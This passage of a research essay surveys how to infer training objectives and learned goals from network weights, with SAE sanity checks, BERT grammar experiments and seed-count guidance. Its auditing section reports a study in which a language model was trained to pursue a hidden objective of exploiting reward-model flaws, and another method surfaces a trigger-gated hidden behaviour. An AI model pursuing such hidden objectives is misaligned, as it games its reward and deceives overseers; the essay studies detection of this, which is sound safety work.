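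For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't identify the reward, since the planner can be irrational in all of them.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann list three trivial ways to split any policy:

- a planner that always returns the policy, with a reward of zero
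- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

A short program can build each of these from the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated. Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner in that account also produces an opposite account of nearly equal complexity. The argument depends on measuring simplicity by program length in a "reasonable" programming language, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

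Training has an exact counterpart to the reversed pair. Gradient descent on a loss L and gradient ascent on −L make the same change at every step:

w − η∇L = w + η∇(−L)

Minimising a loss L and maximising −L produce identical final weights. This ambiguity is harmless for the training objective, because the training code shows which procedure the developer used. It is more serious for a learned goal, because nobody wrote down the planner inside the network, if it has one.

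### Several explanations of one small network

Looking inside the network for a separate planner and goal may not remove this ambiguity, because the inner workings of even a tiny network can have more than one correct description. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post, gives an example that can be checked by hand. A network with three hidden neurons computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first two neurons, h₁ and h₂, approximately copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the third, h₃, is close to 1 if both inputs are 1 and close to 0 otherwise.

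The output neuron switches on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½. This condition can be rearranged in two ways:

(h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃) > ½

(1 − h₃) + (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) > 1½

In the upper version, the brackets mean "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the output neuron is an OR gate. In the lower version, they mean "not both" and "at least one", and the same neuron is an AND gate.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively counted the explanations that fit a small network. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They then tested every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 different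 ways. They also started from just two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

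These numbers partly reflect a lenient standard that counts a circuit if it works on its own, even if the full network relies mostly on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out, which might exclude many of the circuits. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since an extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

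An explanation of a network may not need to be unique to be useful, since several can be equally good at predicting what the network will do or how to change it. But the choice between them can matter a great deal to someone looking for a learned goal. If one description contains a stored goal and another, equally accurate one contains only a collection of habits, finding the first does not show that the network has a goal.

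### What classifiers can read from weights

An observer cannot recover the training objective from weights alone if any objective is possible. A short list of candidates makes the task much easier. For example, suppose a single weight was trained to full convergence with no penalty, and its target was either 0.5 or 1. If the weight ends at 0.5, the target was 0.5. Classifiers trained on other networks' weights work under this kind of restriction, because they choose from a fixed list of answers.

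Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers, choosing the settings for each at random. The options included five datasets, three optimisers, four activation functions (the function each neuron applies to its summed input) and four ways to initialise the weights. After setting aside the networks that failed to learn, they trained other models to identify these settings from the weights alone.

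The best classifiers, given all of a network's weights, identified every setting tested fairly accurately except the batch size. A simple linear classifier came close to the best results using only summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and percentiles. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, were enough to identify many of the settings.

Different training settings were detectable in different parts of the network. The dataset was easiest to identify from the first layer's filters, particularly from how sharply neighbouring weights differed. These filters detect edges, so they depend directly on what the images look like. The optimiser was easiest to identify from the convolutional layers' biases, the constants added to each channel. Traces of the initialisation faded fastest in the first and last layers but remained easy to find elsewhere.

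Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that initialisation, activation function and optimiser are generally easier to identify than the dataset. This fits the evidence that these choices shape weights independently of the loss. The ranking depends on which options they compared. One initialisation set every weight to 0.1, another drew weights with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two scaled random weights to the size of the layer. These differ much more than the settings most developers would choose between. Random guessing is also right more often with three optimisers than with five datasets.

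The experiment shows that weights contain a detailed record of the training recipe. But all 16,000 networks were trained with the same loss, cross-entropy, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about whether a classifier could identify the loss.

### Reading what a network learned to recognise

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, came closer to recovering an objective by varying what the networks had to recognise. He started with a small pretrained image classifier, reset about 400,000 of its 1.2 million weights, and retrained them to distinguish one of 1,000 classes from all the others. He repeated this 60,000 times with randomly chosen classes. A network with 400 million weights then learned to identify the class from the retrained weights.

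At first, the correct class was among its ten best guesses only 47% of the time. The main difficulty was that the neurons in a hidden layer can change places without affecting the network's output, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 128 neurons has more than 10²¹⁵ possible orders, and a reader that has seen a network in one order may not recognise it in another. Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of every network to the training data. The top guess was then correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

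This is a strong result, although the set-up made the task easier. All the networks shared the same pretrained early layers, so the retrained weights received the same features in the same order. Networks trained entirely from scratch would not have this in common.

The reader was much less reliable on networks that had learned to recognise two classes instead of one, a small change in the type of objective. Its top two predictions included at least one of the two classes in 28.8% of cases, but both in only 1.4%. Its top 100 predictions included both in 45.7% of cases. These results are still far better than chance.

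Atkinson also trained networks of about 5,000 weights on strings of letters. Some learned to accept any string made only of the letter "a", and others learned to accept such a string only if its length was even. Another network learned to identify which type a network was from its weights, but it needed more than 100,000 example networks to do this well. Collecting that many is realistic only for tiny networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still lists large models among the field's open problems.

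The survey describes many methods that treat two sets of weights as the same if they compute the same function. This helps identify what a network does, but it can remove evidence of how the network was trained. For example, a method that ignores the scale of the weights in a normalised layer loses a clue to the learning rate and weight decay.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier can identify an objective correctly without detecting any effect of that objective. Suppose that developers always train with objective P at a learning rate of 0.001 and with objective Q at 0.00025, and use a weight decay of 0.1 for both. The equilibrium formula for AdamW then gives a typical weight of about 0.07 for networks trained with P and 0.035 for those trained with Q. A classifier that labels a network "P" whenever its typical weight is above 0.05, and "Q" otherwise, is right every time.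 But it mislabels a network trained with P at the lower learning rate as "Q".

A classifier that counted unchanged weights to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning might be detecting a difference in learning rate instead, since the two methods usually use different learning rates. Testing the classifier on new networks would not expose this mistake if their learning rates differed in the same way.

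Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, provides a measured example of such a shortcut. He trained collections of small image classifiers with different settings. In some collections, every combination of settings used the same random seeds, and in others the seeds differed. Linear models then tried to identify the initialisation method and the activation function, either from all the weights or from summary statistics for each layer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, their accuracy was:

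| Setting to identify | Information used | Same seeds | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation method | All weights | 94.3% | 42.6% |
| Initialisation method | Layer statistics | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Activation function | All weights | 81.2% | 45.5% |
| Activation function | Layer statistics | 76.8% | 78.5% |

When seeds are shared, an initialisation method produces the same starting weights every time. A model given all the weights can learn to recognise those particular numbers, which doesn't help with a network that has a different seed. Predictions from layer statistics are less accurate when seeds are shared but remain accurate when seeds change, so they are much better evidence of how the initialisation method itself affects the weights.

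Atkinson looked for a different shortcut by scrambling the neurons in a layer without moving their connections to match. This should destroy what the network has learned but leaves the distribution of its weights almost the same. His reader still identified the original class much more often than chance after one layer had been scrambled, but its accuracy fell as he scrambled more. The reader therefore relied partly on the statistics of the weights and partly on how the neurons were connected.

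Even a classifier that avoids every shortcut can only choose among the labels it was trained on. Eilertsen and colleagues trained their models to distinguish three optimisers, so the models would assign a network trained with Muon to one of those three.

### Reading the changes made by fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from removes much of the effect of pretraining, which both models share. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and subtracted the original model's activations on the first few tokens from the fine-tuned model's. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data and revealed its subject.

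The traces were much weaker when the fine-tuning data also contained ordinary pretraining text. Minder and colleagues suggest that training on one narrow subject teaches the model a constant bias towards that subject, which a more varied dataset would discourage. Their method may therefore work better on models that researchers build for experiments than on commercial models trained on a broad mixture.

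Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made many fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change, and trained a small add-on that makes such a version describe its change in words. The add-on also worked on fine-tuned versions that were not used to train it. For example, it could get a model to report a hidden behaviour that normally appears only after a particular trigger.

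Both methods mainly recover what the model learned, such as a subject or a behaviour. They don't show which training objective produced it. A developer could train a model to write about baking by having it imitate recipes or by rewarding it for mentioning cakes, and the methods might give similar results for the two models.

### Subtracting one goal from another

A more ambitious idea is to use weight differences to find where a network stores its goal. The experimenter trains an agent on reward A until it knows its environment well, then trains it on a very different reward, B, in the same environment. If the agent already has all the knowledge it needs, the weight changes from the second stage should mostly reflect the change in its goal.

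This only works if the agent stores its goal separately and uses it to work out what to do. If training has built habits directly into the weights, such as always moving right, changing the reward means replacing those habits. The agent may also start to represent parts of the environment that did not matter under reward A, or find a more compact way to store what it knows. The difference in weights combines all these changes.

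One possible check is to subtract the difference from the original agent instead of adding it. If the difference represents "pursue B", the resulting agent should avoid B, perhaps after a little more training on A to repair damage from the subtraction. In an informal trial, a small reinforcement learning model showed no such tendency.

Reversing a change in a network's weights does not always reverse the change's effect on the output. In the two-weight network that computes ab, suppose that a = b = 1, so the output is 1, and that further training moves both weights to 3, raising the output to 9. Training has added 2 to each weight. Subtracting 2 from each original weight instead gives a = b = −1, which leaves the output at 1 rather than lowering it.

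Repeating the second stage with many different rewards and averaging the differences might cancel some of the unrelated changes, but it would also cancel the changes that encode the new goals, because those differ from run to run. The average would keep changes that happen in every run, such as shrinkage from weight decay or the loss of habits that served only reward A. Averaging the size of the changes instead of their direction would keep the places that store the goal, along with any others that change whenever training resumes.

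The agent might also have no stored goal. It could instead have a set of habits that different situations trigger, or its weights might make it follow a cue in the environment that indicates what to pursue. In either case, the experimenter would find a difference in weights and could easily mistake it for a goal.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether investigators could discover a language model's learned goal without being told what to look for (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). To give the model this goal, the researchers first trained it on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit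 some of these flaws.

Marks and colleagues deliberately left some flaws out of this second stage, and the model exploited them even though it had not been rewarded for doing so. It therefore seemed to have learned the general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than only the specific behaviour it was trained on.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model and tried to explain its cause. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

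The successful teams combined searches of the training data, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features that researchers can try to interpret. A feature related to reward models could suggest what to search for in the data, and the documents found there could suggest what to test in the model's behaviour. Because these teams had the training data as well as the weights, their success does not show that the weights alone would have been enough. The fourth team had neither, so its failure does not show which kind of access mattered more.

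## Experiments that test a claim about why a pattern arose

Investigators who can train more networks aren't limited to examining finished weights. They can compare the original network with one that has learned nothing, change one part of the training procedure, or block the pattern during training. Each experiment tests a different claim, and it is easy to misread support for one as support for another.

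### Networks that have learned nothing

If a pattern also appears in an untrained network, learning isn't needed to explain it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and redrew the maps. Some methods' maps changed a lot. Those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed even after the upper layers were random, so they could not be explaining what those layers had learned. They looked convincing largely because they traced the edges of objects.

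Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network has the same architecture, optimiser, loss and images as the original, but it can only memorise which label goes with which image. Unlike an untrained network, this baseline removes only the real relation between images and labels, which makes it useful for studying weight patterns. A pattern that still appears can't depend on that relation, although it may come from the optimiser, the weight decay or the images. For example, the typical weight size that AdamW settles at should be about the same with shuffled labels, because the formula for that size contains neither the data nor the loss.

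### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, the tool that helped teams look for a model's hidden objective. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each of a network's activations from a few of its many learned directions, called latents. In the main experiments, the autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and used 32 latents for each activation.

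To score a latent automatically, a language model reads passages where the latent is active and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages are ones where the latent is active. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each autoencoder, for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models at the start of training, and with models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

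In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The control suggests that random transformers score so well because a given token has the same embedding every time it occurs. In the control, the embedding is different each time, which removes this regularity. The layers of a random transformer preserve much of it, so an autoencoder can find a direction that corresponds to the token. One latent from an untrained model responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Such latents are very easy to explain, but they reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

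Heap and colleagues could still tell the trained models from the random ones by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain.

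A respondent in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, drawing on comments from other interpretability researchers, accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring method. This is compatible with the claims of Heap and colleagues, who don't deny that autoencoders find learned features in trained models and who note that earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Their result is strong evidence that a high average score doesn't prove learning, but only weak evidence against the features themselves.

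In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained transformer but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In some versions, they fixed either the latents' directions at random values or the weights that determine when each latent responds. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. This leaves more room for learning than it may seem to, because such a direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a feature unrelated to its starting value.

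The benchmarks may also fail to distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two metrics in the standard test suite were too unreliable to use.

A null comparison can also mislead if the baseline differs from the trained network in ways other than its lack of learning. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random models with realistic weight sizes resembled the trained models more than models at the start of training did. Part of the difference between a trained network and its starting point may therefore come from the size of the weights.

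### Changing two suspected causes

A null comparison can show that training produces a pattern, but not which part of training does. An experimenter can find out by retraining the network with one factor changed and everything else the same.

Two suspected causes require all four combinations, as with the stripes that depend on both pooling and upright photographs. Suppose that 60% of neurons show a pattern when factors A and B are both present, and 30% when only one of them is. Those three results fit two quite different explanations:

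| Factors present | Each factor has its own effect | The factors work only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 30% |
| Only A | 30% | 30% |
| Only B | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Only the network with neither factor distinguishes them. The usual measure of how much the factors depend on each other is called the interaction:

(both) − (only A) − (only B) + (neither)

It is 0 for independent effects and 30 percentage points for the joint effect.

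The interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the share is 10% with neither A nor B, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. The interaction is 20 points when measured as a difference, but there is none when measured as a ratio, because A doubles the share and B triples it whether or not the other is present. An experimenter should therefore decide before the experiment whether the claim is about differences or ratios.

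It is also hard to change only one factor. For example, rotating a language model's starting weights before reinforcement learning changed which individual weights were small. The altered network may also train best at a different learning rate. If the experimenter keeps the old rate, the altered network may look worse only because its training is poorly tuned, but if each network is tuned separately, a difference in the weights may come from the learning rate. Reporting both comparisons shows how much the result depends on this choice.

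### Grammar in attention heads

Another way to test such a claim is to watch the pattern form during training and then interfere. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, an early transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation. If the verb in "the bird builds nests" is hidden, one head may attend mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. BERT isn't explicitly trained on grammar, so a natural hypothesis is that the structure emerged because it helps predict words.

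Two studies from 2019 seemed to support this. Clark and colleagues showed that the heads' attention matches the relations linguists draw between words. Voita and colleagues showed that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing other heads. But the heads might be vestigial. Removing them could then disrupt later parts of the network that had adapted to their output, even if the network could have learned equally well without them.

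Chen and colleagues measured the structure by treating each attention head as a simple parser. For each word, the head's predicted grammatical partner is the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction. They chose the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its predictions were right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

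### Why finished models gave the wrong impression

If the structure supports grammar, models with more of it should presumably do better on BLiMP. But Saphra reports in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay about the study, that across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, the parsing score had no significant correlation with grammatical ability or loss.

Saphra warns that the models may simply have been too similar. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each extra point of parsing score adds 0.2 points to grammatical accuracy. Finished models typically differ by about 1 point in parsing score, and unrelated causes shift their accuracy by about 2 points. The correlation is then

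0.2 / √(0.2² + 2²) ≈ 0.1

With 25 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. Yet a model that never developed the structure might score 30 points lower as a parser, and therefore 6 points lower on grammar. The sample contains no such model, because ordinary training always produces the structure.

Checkpoints provide much more variation. Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three seeds and found that the parsing score shot up about 20,000 steps into training, as the loss fell steeply. Grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. To locate these jumps without relying on the eye, they looked for the step t where the curve f bends upwards most sharply:

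[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the rise over the next Δ steps minus the rise over the previous Δ. The order of the jumps fits the idea that grammatical ability depends on the structure, but a third change in the network could have caused both.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

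L₀ is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words. The sum covers every pair of grammatically connected words, which an automatic parser identified in advance. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the strongest attention from i to j in any head, plus the strongest from j to i. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards the attention.

The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors. The loss is the usual word-prediction loss, and GLUE is a collection of language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

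| Training | Loss | GLUE score | Grammatical ability (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in parsing score and reduced grammatical ability. Promoting it made both parsing score and grammatical ability jump earlier. Together with the order of events in ordinary training, this is good evidence that the structure helps BERT learn grammar, which the 25 finished models had not shown.

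Chen and colleagues' claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong in general. The suppressed models still chose the right sentence 67% of the time, well above chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

Promoting this structure throughout training left the final grammar score unchanged and raised the loss even more than suppressing it did. This rules out the idea that training favours as much of the structure as possible. The model apparently needs some attention for other purposes.

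Suppressing the structure also revealed a competing strategy. The suppressed models improved suddenly at about 6,000 steps, before ordinary models developed the structure, and for a while had a lower loss than ordinary models. Chen and colleagues therefore tried suppressing the structure only at the start of training. Ending the suppression after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, but this advantage faded in longer runs. Ending it during the sudden improvement gave the worst models, and continuing it for much longer prevented the structure from ever forming abruptly, as it usually does.

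Competing strategies may also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that first learn to use examples in their input and later replace this with a strategy that relies more on information stored in the weights. They found that the two strategies share some circuits. In such a case, suppressing a pattern used by one strategy could also damage the other, and the drop in performance would make the pattern seem more important than it is.

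The penalty in the grammar experiment discourages attention between words that are often close together and informative about each other, so it could hurt prediction for reasons unrelated to grammar. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to pairs of words that are just as far apart but have no grammatical connection. If this harmed grammatical ability as much, the original result would provide little evidence about the structure.

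### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test an interpretation method on a problem whose answer they already know. They choose a circuit, train a network to reproduce its behaviour, and check whether the method recovers the circuit from the trained weights.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of a few features from a known set of 3,200. Some features appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

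The failure is convincing because the artificial data matched the method's assumptions. A success would have been weaker evidence, since real networks may not combine features in the way the method assumes.

### Weights that training did not aim for

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) also used a simple network with a planted circuit to show that a large connection in a trained network can be a side effect of compression.

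A smaller example shows how such accidents arise. Suppose a network should copy three inputs to three outputs through only two dimensions. It can represent the inputs as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and read each output along the matching arrow. The effective weight from each input to its own output is then 1, and the effective weight to each of the other two outputs is cos 120° = −0.5. The intended circuit has no connections to those other outputs, and these unwanted connections are called interference weights.

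A connection that belongs to the circuit lowers the loss, while an interference weight raises it or makes no difference. For example, if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, then output 1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25. Removing the interference weight from input 2 to output 1 brings the output to 1 and the error to zero. Removing the circuit's connection from input 1 to output 1 leaves −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the error rises to 1.

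Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) report in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that, in the earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the planted circuit. They then applied this rule to a real but very small language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one interpretable part on another. For example, one virtual weight sets how much the current token "IN" raises the score of "E" as the next token.

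They called a weight's effect on the loss its helpfulness. For a virtual weight w that acts directly on a token's score, removing it changes the loss on one prediction by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · [token is correct]

Here s is the strength of the incoming signal, p is the probability the model assigns to the token, and the bracket is 1 if the token comes next and 0 otherwise. With sw = 2 and p = 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.30 when it is wrong. If these values stay the same, the weight helps on average only if the token is correct more than about 15% of the time.

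In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only hurt the model's predictions. Someone who ranked the weights by size would mistake it for the most important thing the model had learned about "IN".

Because calculating helpfulness for every weight takes a lot of compute, Turner and colleagues also measured effectiveness, which is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, far less than removing the smallest weights did. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness alone could not separate the two.

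It is harder to judge how well helpfulness identifies interference in the language model. Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, so measuring its effect on the loss applies the definition rather than testing it. Only the toy model has a planted circuit to check the measure against. The "utions" example provides more independent evidence, because the training data confirm that the connection was never useful.

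A weight may have become helpful by accident, so its helpfulness doesn't show why it arose. Helpfulness also didn't lead to a simple description of the model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect, which suggests well over 100 million helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. But Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping only 2.43% of all virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness.

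### How many runs are enough

All these comparisons need repeated runs, because networks trained with different seeds differ even when nothing else changes. If two training set-ups give results with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the real difference between their averages is d, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

n = 7.85 · (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

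Chen and colleagues, for example, report standard errors over three runs, so multiplying each by √3 gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

| Compared with ordinary BERT | Measure | Difference | Runs needed per set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed throughout | Loss | 0.25 | 2 |
| Suppressed throughout | Grammatical ability | 0.07 | 7 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | Loss | 0.02 | 12 |

The formula gives less than one run for the difference of 0.25, but measuring any variation takes at least two, so three runs were plenty to show that suppression raises the loss. Three were fewer than ideal for the effect on grammar, where the difference is only about 1.9 times its standard error. Chen and colleagues report that effect as significant under a one-sided test, and the missing jump during training also supports it. The benefit of brief suppression is the least certain. The published losses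 are also rounded, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.03. That alone would put the number of runs needed between about 5 and nearly 50, and rounding in the standard errors widens the range further.

An interaction between two factors is harder to measure than a single difference because it combines the noise from four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many runs per combination and four times as many in total.

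Repeating a training run can show that a pattern is typical of the training procedure, but not why the procedure produces it. For example, a side effect of the Adam optimizer can appear in every run.

### A proposed test of the mixing weights

The experiment proposed below combines these designs to test a claim that so far rests on one run. Müller asked whether the late layers of his speedrun model rely more on the input embeddings when training moves to longer sequences.

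In the original run, the learning rate started falling at about step 2,000, and the second increase in sequence length began at about step 4,000. The experimenter would train four versions of the model, with or without that second increase and with either the original fall in the learning rate or a constant rate. All four would use the same number of tokens per step.

The scalars themselves would be a poor measure of reliance, since other weights can compensate for their size and sign. A better one is to replace the input embedding in the last few layers with that of a random token from the same text, and record how much the loss rises. The experimenter would do this at step 4,000 and at the end, using the same text and sequence length for every model. The explanations predict different changes in reliance between those two points:

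| Second increase in length | Learning rate | If longer sequences cause it | If the falling rate causes it | If both are needed | If it comes with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falls | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Yes | Constant | Rises | No change | No change | Rises |
| No | Falls | No change | Rises | No change | Rises |
| No | Constant | No change | No change | No change | Rises |

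Suppose the measure varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, and a difference of 0.05 would be worth finding. Three runs per combination would be roughly enough to detect the average effect of either schedule, because each comparison uses all 12 runs. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 would take about 12 runs per combination, or 48 in total. A later version of the model needed 23 minutes per run on eight H100 chips, so 48 runs would take about 18 hours.

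A falling learning rate also gives the model a lower final loss, and a better model might rely more on the embeddings for that reason alone. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss would help check this. Even if longer sequences are the cause, the experiment wouldn't show that the extra reliance helps the model handle them. To test that, the experimenter would have to keep the reliance from increasing as the sequences grow and see whether the loss is higher as a result.

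### Matching the test to the claim

The table gives the weakest adequate test for each kind of claim. Every test that involves training needs enough seeds to detect the expected difference.

| Claim | Weakest adequate test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is typical of this training procedure | Repeat the training with different seeds | The pattern appears in only a few runs |
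| Training produces the pattern | Compare with untrained networks that have similar weight sizes | They show the same pattern |
| An interpretation reflects what the network learned | Apply the same method to a randomised network | It gives an equally convincing interpretation |
| The pattern depends on the real labels | Retrain with shuffled labels | The pattern stays the same |
| A design choice causes the pattern | Retrain with only that choice changed | The pattern stays the same |
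| Two factors cause the pattern together | Train all four combinations | The interaction is close to zero |
| The training objective causes the pattern | Change the loss and keep the rest of the procedure the same | The pattern stays the same |
| The starting weights determine where the pattern appears | Make a function-preserving change to them, then retrain | The pattern appears in the same places |
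| The finished network uses the pattern | Remove it, and compare with removing something similar | Both removals do equal damage |
| The network needs the pattern to learn an ability | Suppress it throughout training, with a control penalty of equal strength | The ability develops normally, or the control does equal damage |
| A measure identifies the weights that belong to a circuit | Test it on networks with a planted circuit | It selects the wrong weights |
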